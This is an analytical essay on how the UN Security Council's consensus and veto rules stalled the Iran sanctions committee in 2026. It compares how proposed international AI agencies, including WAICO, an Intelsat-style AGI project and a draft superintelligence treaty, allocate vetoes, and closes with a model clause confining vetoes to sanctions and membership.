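China and Russia could not stop the meeting. On 12 March Russia demanded a procedural vote, arguing that the agenda item for the debate, "Non-proliferation", was no longer on the Council's list. Eleven members voted for the agenda, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Even if Russia was right that the item had lapsed, nine members could put the subject back on the agenda, so the vote decided whether the Council would meet but not whether the sanctions were in force.

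The American delegate then argued that by blocking the report, Russia and China had shown that the committee existed. This does not follow, because a state can object to a document on the ground that nobody has the authority to issue it. Russia and China had repeatedly said that this was their position.

In June, under Colombia's presidency, China and Russia again blocked the programme of work and the report, and the Council again voted eleven to two to hold the meeting. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a note published just before that meeting, adds that the committee had by then received thirteen requests for exemptions. The committee had also failed to approve an American update to the list of people and companies under sanctions, and eight experts whom the UN's political chief had proposed for the panel. China and Russia had apparently opposed both.

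On 9 September the IAEA's Board, where no state has a veto, referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight states abstaining, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. The Council met the next day. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not allow the return of sanctions "under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)).

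The panel of experts had a mandate only until 26 September, whereas the committee has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). Russia and China could have abolished the committee only through a new decision, which the Western members could have vetoed. Keeping the panel also required a new decision, and Russia and China vetoed the extension on 17 September. The panel's members had never taken up their posts.

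The same two states were in the minority throughout the year, but what they could block depended on how each decision was made.

| Step | Agreement required | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting on the committee's work | Nine votes, no veto | Held in March and June |
| Refer Iran to the Council | Majority of the IAEA Board | Adopted |
| Include the meeting in the monthly programme of work | All fifteen Council members | Blocked twice |
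| Issue the committee's report | All fifteen | Blocked twice |
| Update the sanctions list, appoint the experts | All fifteen | Blocked |
| Appoint chairs of the Council's committees | All fifteen | Blocked |
| Extend the panel's mandate | Nine votes, subject to veto | Vetoed |
| Release frozen assets in particular cases | No objection from any of the fifteen | Allowed |

Russia and China had little reason to stop the last of these, because an exemption relaxes the sanctions they oppose.

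### Consensus in the committees

Only one of the blocked steps involved a veto under Article 27. For the others, Russia and China relied on consensus, which the Council's sanctions committees and working groups use for almost all their decisions. All fifteen Council members sit on each committee, and any of them can block a decision by objecting.

An elected member therefore has the same formal power in a committee as a permanent one, but finds it harder to use because a permanent member can wait for the elected member's two-year term to end. An objection in a committee also attracts less attention than a veto. Members cast vetoes in public, and since 2022 the Assembly has had a standing rule to debate each one, but it has no such rule for objections in committees.

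Consensus may also help explain why nobody has needed a double veto for so long. In the 1940s the Soviet Union feared that a majority would create a commission and then direct its work. Today a permanent member can agree to create a sanctions committee and still control what it does, because the committee cannot add a name to its list or approve a report without that member's consent. The member therefore has less reason to insist that each small step is substantive.

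### The deadlock over chairs

Consensus had its widest effect on the choice of committee chairs. The chairs run meetings, brief the Council and manage requests to add or remove names from sanctions lists. Elected members have nearly always filled these posts. According to Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026), the incoming and continuing elected members agree on a list, then send it to the permanent members for approval. Members treat the list as a package, so no appointment is final until all of them are. The president publishes the result in a note, which also needs consensus (Security Council Report, *May 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

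Members aim to reach a provisional agreement by 1 October of the previous year and have never managed it. For 2025 they did not finish until 29 May of that year. For 2026 the elected members had a list ready by October 2025, but the permanent members did not respond until late December. The United States raised the first obstacle by opposing Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee, apparently because of tension between the two countries' presidents, and Colombia gave up its claim.

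The Iran committee was then much harder to settle, because China and Russia rejected any list that included it and the Western members insisted on including it. In the June debate, Russia accused the Europeans of "holding the entire Council hostage" (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). Either side could have unblocked the other committees by giving way on this one.

Colombia proposed a workaround in the spring. Members would agree orally on a chair for the Iran committee and inform the Secretariat. The committee would then meet and appoint that chair itself, which a presidential note of 1998 allows. Finally, the Council's president would publish a list of all the other chairs, without mentioning the Iran committee. The Western permanent members accepted this, although they had strongly opposed separating the committee from the package. China and Russia apparently disliked the plan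 because the committee would have to meet, and it did not resolve their objection to the committee's existence.

On 19 August the ten elected members and the five states due to join the Council in 2027 jointly protested at the longest delay in its history. They did not name the members responsible, but Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of sanctions (Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Nebenzya replied that Western members refused to reconsider sanctions on North Korea, Sudan, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, even though the sanctions no longer fitted conditions there.

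#### Working without chairs

If members have not agreed on the chairs by January 1, the responsibilities of all the chairs pass to the Council's president for January, under a rule quoted on the website of the handbook The Procedure of the UN Security Council. The rule does not cover later months, so members informally agreed to let later presidents take on these responsibilities, first in 2025 and again in 2026.

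One delegation cannot do the work of all the chairs as well as its own. Presidents handled requests for exemptions and new listings, and between March and June they chaired seven informal meetings on experts' reports, but other work stopped. Security Council Report found that the working group on children and armed conflict had adopted no conclusions on seven country reports from 2025. Some members apparently preferred to keep the arrangement inadequate, because committees that ran normally would reduce the pressure to compromise.

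The presidency also rotates to the members that caused the deadlock. China held it in May and declined to circulate the Iran committee's draft report, so Colombia had to circulate it when its turn came in June. As with presidential rulings in the 1940s, what happened to a disputed text depended on which member was president at the time.

#### Could a majority appoint the chairs?

Nine members could try to appoint the chairs by a procedural vote. The San Francisco Statement treats the creation of the Council's own bodies as procedural, and appointing a chair for an existing body is a smaller step. China and Russia would surely reply that appointing a chair for the Iran committee presupposes that the sanctions are in force, which is a substantive question. The Council would then have to vote on the preliminary question for the first time since 1959.

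The elected members have not asked for such a vote. In a joint statement to the August debate, they called for time-limited emergency arrangements and longer terms for chairs, but said that these should respect the principle of consensus. A vote would also be of limited use to them, because China and Russia could still block every report and listing in the new chair's committee.

Other proposals for handling failures to agree are less confrontational. Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who directs Security Council Report, proposed in the same debate that uncontested appointments should go ahead while members argue over the rest. Thompson also suggested letting chairs serve for two years, and giving each committee a vice-chair who stays on the Council and takes over if the chair's post falls vacant. Security Council Report has raised the possibility of assigning posts by alphabetical order, regional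 rotation or lot, which would leave members nothing to negotiate.

Separating the uncontested posts would have helped most in 2026, since nearly all the disagreement was about one committee. But it would remove the leverage each side gets from holding up the rest. Members adopt changes to their working methods by consensus, so the states that benefit from the present system can block its reform.

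### Where the dispute stands

After the September veto, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated (Anadolu Agency). Both steps still need Russian and Chinese consent. France raised the idea of a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one a group of governments formed after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in March 2024 (Associated Press). By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions (Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

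A team of willing governments needs no vote in the Council, so Russia and China cannot veto it. But they can dismiss its findings as the work of their opponents more easily than those of a panel the Council itself had appointed. An American delegate had described the panel as the Council's main source of impartial evidence on breaches of the sanctions, and a team drawn from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could hardly claim to be as impartial.

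The Iran committee still had neither a chair nor experts when the Council debated it on 10 September. Other committees kept acting where nobody objected. On 24 November, for instance, the Libya committee added a ship to its sanctions list (Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026)). The delay had also kept the incoming members from starting to negotiate the posts for 2027. If the deadlock lasts until the end of December, 2026 will be the first full year without an agreed list of chairs since presidents began recording them in 1979.

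## 2023 to 2026: where proposals for an AI agency place vetoes

In 2026, while the Security Council was failing to appoint its committee chairs, China was setting up an international AI organisation in which no state would have a permanent veto. Twenty-nine governments signed the organisation's founding treaty in July. Researchers have proposed agencies with much greater powers over AI, and their designs let one or two governments block almost any decision.

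Detailed proposals began to appear in 2023. Robert Trager and co-authors suggested an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries regulate civilian AI to a common standard, much as ICAO does for aviation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows some principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for delaying superintelligence and building international institutions in the meantime.

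Three later designs specify who votes and what majority a decision needs. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one that governments have signed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across intellectual tasks. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition.

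| Design | Who votes | Agreement required | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | All member states | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of members present and voting | Nobody, unless very few members vote |
| Intelsat plan for AGI | Investing states, by share of equity | Simple majority for most decisions; two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members for major ones | The United States |
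| Superintelligence agreement | The United States and China at first | Consensus | Either of them |

None of the three designs limits the veto to enforcement, as Evatt wanted in 1945, or to membership and amendments. WAICO's listed functions do not include inspection or punishment, so it has no enforcement decisions to veto. In the other two, the most powerful states can also block routine and technical decisions.

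### No veto: WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and governments signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Eight more states soon joined the original 29, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a note from SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China. The note's list of 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa, but not the United States.

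Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat. Under Article 7, the Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all member states and should decide by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

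With 37 members, the quorum is 25. If all 37 attend and vote, 25 votes carry a decision and 13 can defeat it. Thirteen members could also stop the Council from deciding anything by staying away, which would leave it one short of a quorum. China has one vote, so it would need 12 other members to join it in doing either.

An exception is a meeting of two members, where each state has a veto. Such a meeting is possible because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and with three members the quorum is two. If either state votes against, the proposal has only half the votes, short of the required two-thirds, and fails. The veto disappears as more states join and attend. Magliveras warns that one vote in favour could carry a decision at a meeting of two, but that is true only if the other member abstains and the Council does not count abstentions as votes. Magliveras also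 calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the 29 original signatories, but the quorum would be 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 14.

Article 7 has one voting rule for the Council's decisions, so members have no reason to argue about whether a proposal is procedural or substantive. They may still argue about whether they have exhausted every effort to reach consensus, and a state that expects to lose can propose another round of talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by fixing the delay before a vote at 24 hours. In WAICO, much may depend on the Council's elected chairperson, whose powers the agreement does not define. Magliveras expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure, so disputes over the chairperson's rulings, like those in the Security Council in 1948 and 1950, are quite possible.

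Membership is open to any state, and the organisation's Council approves applications. No single member can block an applicant, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block a state from joining the UN. The Council must also approve money from companies, individuals and other outside donors, and may accept it only if it does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

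The Chinese government has not explained WAICO's voting rule. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes a body based on "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", but does not mention votes. One likely reason is that governments have little to fear from being outvoted. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and its functions are mostly cooperative: matching supply with demand, training, joint research, sharing good practice, and aligning national rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. If it tries, members that were content to be outvoted on training programmes may want more protection against being outvoted.

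China may also not need a veto to get its way. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities, and that it is unclear whether the organisation will be truly pluralist or will in effect adopt Chinese standards. A government that relies on Chinese models and engineers is unlikely to join a majority against China on a technical standard. Equal votes still matter, because members can jointly reject a Chinese proposal and China could not overrule them.

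### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, made the founding decisions for the United Nations' own two AI bodies. In August 2025 it adopted a resolution setting the terms of reference for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026.

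The Assembly also decides who sits on the panel. On 12 February 2026 it voted overwhelmingly to approve the 40 members over strong US objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The United States lost little by being outvoted. Magliveras notes that these initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate it. The panel can still influence governments by shaping what they accept as the scientific evidence, which is presumably one reason to object to it. Magliveras also suggests that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN might have to involve it in the Global Dialogue, though how much influence it would have there is unclear. A decision by two-thirds of WAICO's members might then affect states that never joined.

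### The largest shareholder's veto: an Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* starts from the opposite concern, how to persuade the United States to share control of a technology in which it leads. Members of the project would invest money, receive equity, and agree to ban all frontier training runs outside it. Equity would determine votes, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of them.

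Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could pass or defeat any of them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could still block these alone, but to pass one it would need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote and the support of enough founding members.

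The requirement for founders' agreement gives smaller partners most of their power. To block a major decision by votes alone, they would need more than a third of the total, or about 70 per cent of the votes that the United States does not hold. But a little over a third of the founding members can also block it, however much they have invested, so four founders out of nine would be enough.

Intelsat had a similar balance in its early years. Under its interim agreements, substantive decisions needed the American vote plus a margin from other members that ranged from 8.5 to 12.5 per cent, so the United States could block them but could not pass them alone. America's partners later negotiated permanent agreements with a two-thirds rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* did not claim that a multilateral project was the right approach. It left membership, voting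 shares and enforcement in an AI project to future work, and the later proposal supplies the voting shares.

Forethought argues that countries other than the United States should have meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, which Forethought says would make the plan more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives two requirements for any acceptable design: the project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and it should make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

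These aims conflict in the voting rule. A 52 per cent share makes American participation more likely, but it also lets the United States decide most questions alone, even though the other members are supposed to restrain it. They can block only the decisions listed as major. If a simple majority could decide whether a proposal was major, the United States could classify it as ordinary and then pass it with the same 52 per cent. It would then be using control of the category to remove the other members' power to block, whereas a state using the double veto extends its own.

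The plan also gives the founders safeguards that do not depend on voting. The project's data centres would be spread across member countries, with half of the capacity in the United States, and would have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could access. The project would encrypt the finished models and distribute parts of them among the founders. If one government could use a switch without the others, it would have a veto over the whole project, including decisions that formally need only a simple majority. It could not use this veto to reject one policy without stopping everything, but it might threaten to use it to win an argument over an ordinary decision. The founders would therefore need to agree on when they may use the switches.

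### A veto on everything: the superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until it is safe, which they think may take decades. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable.

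Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections. The technical body, which the Director-General heads, tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and maintains the technical rules. The council needs consensus for "all proactive" decisions, and each of its members can also veto the technical body's decisions.

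Other countries that join the coalition have no vote in the Executive Council. The Council can invite some of them to take part in debates and can share sensitive information with them. Only Council members pay for the regular budget.

Scher and colleagues defend these vetoes as a reflection of where power over AI lies. Any agreement depends on the United States and China, and they argue that it can adapt faster if few parties have to approve each change. They expect the other permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states to join only if it is in their interest, and they leave who sits on the Executive Council to negotiation. But each new member would also receive a veto, so enlarging the Council to attract powerful states would make the agreement slower to adapt.

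They write that the Executive Council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, presumably meaning the IAEA's Board. The comparison is misleading because no state has a veto on that Board.

#### Technical limits under a veto

Under the draft, the veto applies even to technical standards. The Director-General can propose changes to the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research, but either government can veto them, leaving the treaty's original limits in force.

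A fixed limit is safer than no limit, but it can weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would reach a level that had required 27 times as much computation at the start. The ban on research is meant to stop this trend, but a government could also veto changes to that ban. A government that wanted more capable AI would only have to veto every proposal to tighten the rules.

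The draft partly addresses this by letting the Director-General impose a change immediately if it is time-sensitive and inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is the only provision in Article III that allows anyone to tighten the rules without first getting both governments' consent.

Disputes over categories are also most likely with emergency orders, since a government that opposed an emergency change would deny that the matter was urgent. Article III does not specify who would settle that disagreement, or whether the Director-General could issue a similar order after the first expired at 30 days. It is also unclear whether an order would last the full 30 days, because one provision keeps it in effect for that time while another lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions. In their commentary,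 Scher and colleagues explain that the technical body's quick decisions stand only if no Council member vetoes them, which suggests that a government on the Council could cancel an emergency order the next day.

The two governments might also fail to agree on a Director-General. Nobody would then have the power to issue emergency orders, much as the Security Council's committees went without chairs in 2026. The draft's list of definitions does not include "proactive", so removing a Director-General might count as a proactive decision that needs consensus. In that case, one government could keep in office an official whom the other no longer trusted.

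Other parts of the draft leave less room for dispute. It measures training by the number of operations, and Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps in past treaties prevented disputes over the meaning of words. The draft gives two ways to count operations, and the higher figure applies. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that it was aiming for superintelligence. As with the fixed penalties in Baruch's plan, states then have to settle a question of fact and do not have to agree on what the developer intended.

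#### Vetoes on single training runs

Under Article IV, a training run in the monitored range can begin only after on-site inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. This applies to every country in the coalition, so a French laboratory would need American and Chinese approval. Article IV sets no grounds on which an inspector may refuse, whereas the seabed convention requires a committee to report the grounds for an objection that blocks consensus.

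The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. Since each Council member can veto that body's decisions, the United States or China could apparently cancel a pause on one of its own runs. If Article III's consensus rule applies to challenge inspections, either government could also block an inspection of its own facilities. Each could retaliate by refusing to approve the other's next run, which might be a stronger deterrent than a vote.

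Scher and colleagues rely less on joint inspection than these gaps suggest, because they expect the two governments to keep verifying each other's conduct with their own satellites, intelligence services and other means. If one government vetoed an inspection, the other would still have its own sources of information, but smaller states would depend on what the two powers chose to tell them.

Enforcement is even looser. In the summary of the plan, the coalition's members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and individual countries could escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. Under Article I, each party must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" that others take against development in states outside the agreement. This nearly reverses the division that Evatt proposed, because the two powers can veto technical rules while much of the enforcement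 depends on governments acting on their own. Governments that disagreed about whether a measure was reasonable would have to use the draft's separate dispute-resolution process.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

China's official statements support international governance of AI in general terms. At the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South and a milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China had invited all parties to join WAICO a month earlier, when it published a white paper on global governance. But the AI governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023, to which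 SESEC traces WAICO, includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles.

Neither Xi's reported remarks nor the foreign ministry's statement on the signing contains a promise to obey a rule that China has voted against. The agreement is better evidence of what Beijing will accept, because China signed a text under which two-thirds of the members can outvote it. That is a real concession, but China made it for an organisation that it had proposed, that has its headquarters in China, and that has no authority over military AI. It is therefore weak evidence of whether China would let a majority set limits on its most advanced models.

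The United States is more hostile. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Five months later it also objected to the scientific panel, even though the panel can only advise.

Both research proposals are meant to make an agency acceptable to Washington, one through a majority of the votes and the other through a veto. Either would protect the United States from rules it opposed, but Kratsios had objected to central control itself, not only to being outvoted. The superintelligence agreement would also require the United States to let Chinese inspectors refuse American training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting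 with transparency and confidence-building measures.

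## Drafting a rule that limits vetoes to sanctions and membership

WAICO's members have no veto, while the draft superintelligence agreement would let the United States and China veto almost everything. A treaty could instead give those two states a veto over only sanctions and membership, and leave other decisions to a majority. The clause below illustrates this for a council of fifteen states. It combines rules from existing treaties, but no government has proposed it.

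1. The council may impose only the penalties named in Annex A. Imposing one on a state, admitting a state, and suspending or expelling a member each need ten votes, and fail if the United States or China votes against.
2. Every other decision needs eight votes. This covers technical standards, inspection orders, findings of non-compliance, budgets and appointments.
3. If a member claims that a proposal falls under paragraph 1, five independent jurists decide the question by majority within fourteen days. If they miss the deadline, paragraph 1 applies unless any ten members vote to apply paragraph 2.
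4. Changing this clause or Annex A requires the consent of three-quarters of all member states, including the United States and China.

### What goes on the list

Negotiators cannot foresee every penalty. If Annex A named fines and export bans but not the loss of access to shared data centres, a majority might cut a state off without facing a veto. A broad phrase such as "coercive measures" would close the gap, but a veto holder could then dispute its meaning whenever the council acted. Paragraph 1 therefore limits the agency's powers along with the veto, so that nobody can impose a penalty that Annex A does not name. This weakens enforcement, because if a state committed a new kind of breach, the agency might have no suitable penalty until its members amended the annex.

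Paragraph 2, the residual rule, reverses Article 27 by requiring a state that wants to use its veto to show that the proposal is on the list. The risk is that eight members could make a momentous decision that nobody foresaw when the treaty was written. For example, they might ban all training above a certain size and call the ban a technical standard. Such a ban could hurt a country with a large AI industry more than any fine. The treaty can reduce this risk by requiring more votes for limits on training than for reporting rules, but it cannot eliminate the risk without restoring the open-ended veto.

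Paragraph 4 prevents other members from stripping the United States and China of their vetoes, and prevents those two from extending their vetoes to standards without persuading most of the membership. But it would also make mistakes in the list very hard to correct. States can leave an amendment waiting for years even when none of them has a veto, as the IAEA amendment of 1999 shows.

### Who decides whether the veto applies

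If a bare majority of eight could decide whether a proposal is subject to the veto, the eight members who supported a proposal could also declare it exempt. They could call a ban on chip exports to China a "supply standard" and pass it over China's objection. The veto would then give little protection to the states that hold it.

Letting the chair rule, subject to reversal by eight votes, would produce nearly the same result. If eight members support a proposal, they can overrule a chair who opposes it, and the other seven are too few to overrule a chair who favors it. The outcome depends on whose turn it is to preside only when some supporters abstain because they are unsure how to classify the proposal, as permanent members did over Czechoslovakia in 1948.

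Independent jurists could rule against either side because they have no vote on the proposal. But a great power would have to let five outsiders decide what its veto covers, and governments would fight over who the five should be. The European Union is now in a dispute of this kind, which shows further practical difficulties.

In late January 2026 the EU adopted a regulation to end all imports of Russian gas by the end of 2027. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 members, but the European Commission treated the ban as trade policy, which needs the support of only 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban, and Hungary then sued, arguing among other things that the ban was effectively a sanction (Gaal 2026, *Could Hungary win its case against the EU's Russian gas ban?*).

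Lawyers and analysts have suggested several ways to tell sanctions from trade policy. Agata Loskot-Strachota, an energy analyst whom Gaal interviewed, said that sanctions are meant to expire once their cause disappears. The EU's energy commissioner had promised that the bloc would not buy Russian gas even after a peace, so by this test the ban looks like trade policy. As a general test this is perverse, because a majority could escape the veto by making a penalty permanent. *Hungary's legal challenge to the Russian gas ban is built on myths*, in Euromaidan Press, describes sanctions as targeted and punitive responses to breaches of international law, and argues that the ban is different because it applies generally across the EU. But the ban is aimed at a single exporter, even though it applies to every importer. Viktor Szep, a legal scholar, relied instead on past practice, which a new agency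 would not have. He told Gaal that the EU had always adopted its sanctions unanimously, whether against Russia, Venezuela or Iran.

The EU's judges have also been slow. Hungary filed its case on 2 February and Slovakia on 24 April, but by 11 November the Court of Justice had announced no hearing in either and the ban remained in force, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ's *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026). Even if Hungary wins, the court may annul the regulation but preserve its effects, because companies will already have built pipelines and signed contracts. In a separate case in September, the EU's General Court dismissed Hungary's challenge to aid for Ukraine from frozen Russian assets, ruling that it had no jurisdiction over decisions on the common foreign and security policy (Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge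 to Russian asset aid* (2026)).

An AI treaty should therefore give its panel fourteen days to decide whether a measure can be vetoed, and express authority to do so however political the subject. The treaty should also suspend the disputed measure during those fourteen days, because a company that has disclosed its training plans cannot take the disclosure back. If the question went to a court that takes years to rule, the same suspension would amount to a veto.

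### Lowering a computing threshold

Suppose that developers must report every training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the council considers lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Eleven members, including China, vote in favour, the United States and one ally vote against, and two members abstain. The American delegate argues that the change amounts to a sanction, because American companies carry out forty of the fifty runs a year that fall between the two thresholds. All these numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every member votes the same way on how to classify the proposal as on the proposal itself.

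The table gives the result under four classification rules. In the last column, two supporters abstain instead, so the count is nine to two with four abstentions.

| Classification rule | Needed to treat the change as a standard | Result at 11–2–2 | Result at 9–2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Statement | Nine votes, including the United States and China | Vetoed | Vetoed |
| Simple majority | Eight votes | Adopted | Adopted |
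| Chemical weapons rule | Ten votes (two-thirds of all members) | Adopted | Vetoed |
| Independent panel | Three of five jurists | Probably adopted | Probably adopted |

The United States casts a double veto under the San Francisco rule, but the objection fails under a simple majority. The outcome depends most on the vote count under the chemical weapons rule. With nine votes, the proposal has more than the eight it needs to pass as a standard, but one fewer than the ten needed to classify it as a standard, so the veto applies.

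Copying the chemical weapons rule word for word into a treaty with vetoes over sanctions would recreate the double veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets the threshold at "the majority required for decisions on matters of substance". In the OPCW's Council, where no member has a veto, that means two-thirds. In a treaty with vetoes over sanctions, the majority required for a sanction would include the consent of the veto holders. Paragraph 3 of the model clause therefore sets the threshold at a fixed number, "any ten members".

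The jurists would have an easier task than the EU's judges because they could compare the proposal with Annex A instead of needing a theory of sanctions. Annex A does not list a duty to report as a penalty, and the duty applies to every state whose developers train at that scale, whether or not the state has broken a rule. The burden falls mostly on the United States because most of the activity takes place there, just as an aviation standard falls mostly on countries with many aircraft. The American case would be much stronger if the text exempted data centres in China, which would be discrimination, or if the lower figure applied only until American companies handed over overdue reports, which would be pressure on a named offender.

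The panel's answer does not depend on the vote count, so eleven members could not avoid a veto by having an export ban classed as a standard. Nor could one member block a standard by having it classed as an export ban.

### Hard cases

The American argument becomes stronger if a penalty follows automatically. Suppose Annex A suspends a state's access to the agency's shared computers for six months whenever one of its developers fails to report a run. If eight members lowered the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, they would extend that penalty to runs that could lawfully go unreported the day before, without any vote on the penalty. A fair solution is to tie the automatic penalty to the threshold in force when the veto holders accepted the penalty. Runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would still have to be reported, but the council would need a separate decision, open to veto, to punish a failure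 to report them. This would leave the new part of the standard with the weakest enforcement.

Automatic penalties cause less trouble when the treaty specifies what triggers them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two full years. Members vote only on whether to excuse a state that could not help falling behind. This works because anyone can check the accounts. It is much harder to establish whether a company deliberately split one training run into several to stay under a threshold.

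An inspection order belongs under the majority rule, despite the chain-of-events argument of 1945, but it may look like a punishment. In July 2020, after finding that Syria had used chemical weapons, the OPCW's Council ordered inspections twice a year at two named sites until it decided to stop them, as HSToday reported. The order was targeted, responded to a breach and was meant to be temporary, so it could count as a sanction under the tests proposed in the gas dispute. Paragraph 2 avoids this problem by naming inspection orders. But an inspection can do real damage if, for example, inspectors halt a large training run for three months. The treaty should cap the length of any interruption and list a longer shutdown in Annex A.

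The usual way to handle non-compliance is to separate the technical question of whether a state broke the rules from the decision about consequences. When the OPCW dealt with Syria, its Council gave the government 90 days to put matters right and decided to recommend action by the Conference if it did not. The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights the following April. In an AI agency, eight members could likewise find that a state had hidden a training run. The United States or China could veto the penalty but not the finding, even if the finding was against itself.

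This separation fails in several situations. Publishing a finding may be most of the punishment, since customers and investors can abandon a company whose model the agency has called dangerous, and other governments can impose penalties. Experts who know what will follow from a finding may slant it. A text that looks technical may also change what is lawful. The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* describes a vote on an "understanding" about spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and the understanding excluded this use. It imposed no penalty, but a government whose police kept relying on the permission to spray these chemicals could now be in breach.

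If a veto holder disputes a finding because of its side effects, the panel should ignore those effects. Every finding worth making has some, so considering them would let veto holders use the chain-of-events argument again.

Suspension is both a sanction and a question of membership, so it stays under the veto. The OPCW's members can restrict a state's rights, but Article VIII forbids them to deprive it of membership, and an AI agency might copy that protection to keep inspectors in the country. The treaty would need to define suspension broadly, or a majority could shut a state out of technical committees and withhold reports that other members receive while leaving it formally a member. It is harder to decide whether the United States and China may veto their own suspension. Allowing this would mean that only other members could be suspended against their will, but without it each would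 be exposed to a vote in which only its rival had a veto, and neither is likely to sign on those terms.

### Blocking without a veto

A state that cannot veto a standard may still be able to deprive the agency that applies it of funding. Each of the main methods needs a rule for what happens when members fail to decide.

If the council adopts no budget by the start of the year, the previous budget should continue, adjusted for inflation. That settles what the agency may lawfully spend, but a large contributor could still stop paying. Under the chemical weapons rule, that member would lose its vote after about two years, and the AI treaty should specify that it loses its veto as well. Until then, the agency would need a reserve and a ceiling on any one member's share of the costs.

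Officials whose terms have ended should stay in office until the council replaces them, but for no more than six months, after which a deputy takes over. Without that limit, members who liked the incumbent would have a reason to stall. If the vote is split among several candidates, the council can drop the one with the fewest votes after each ballot until one candidate has eight votes. The jurists on the panel need the same protection against vacancies, because a late ruling favours the veto under paragraph 3 and a veto holder could gain from empty seats.

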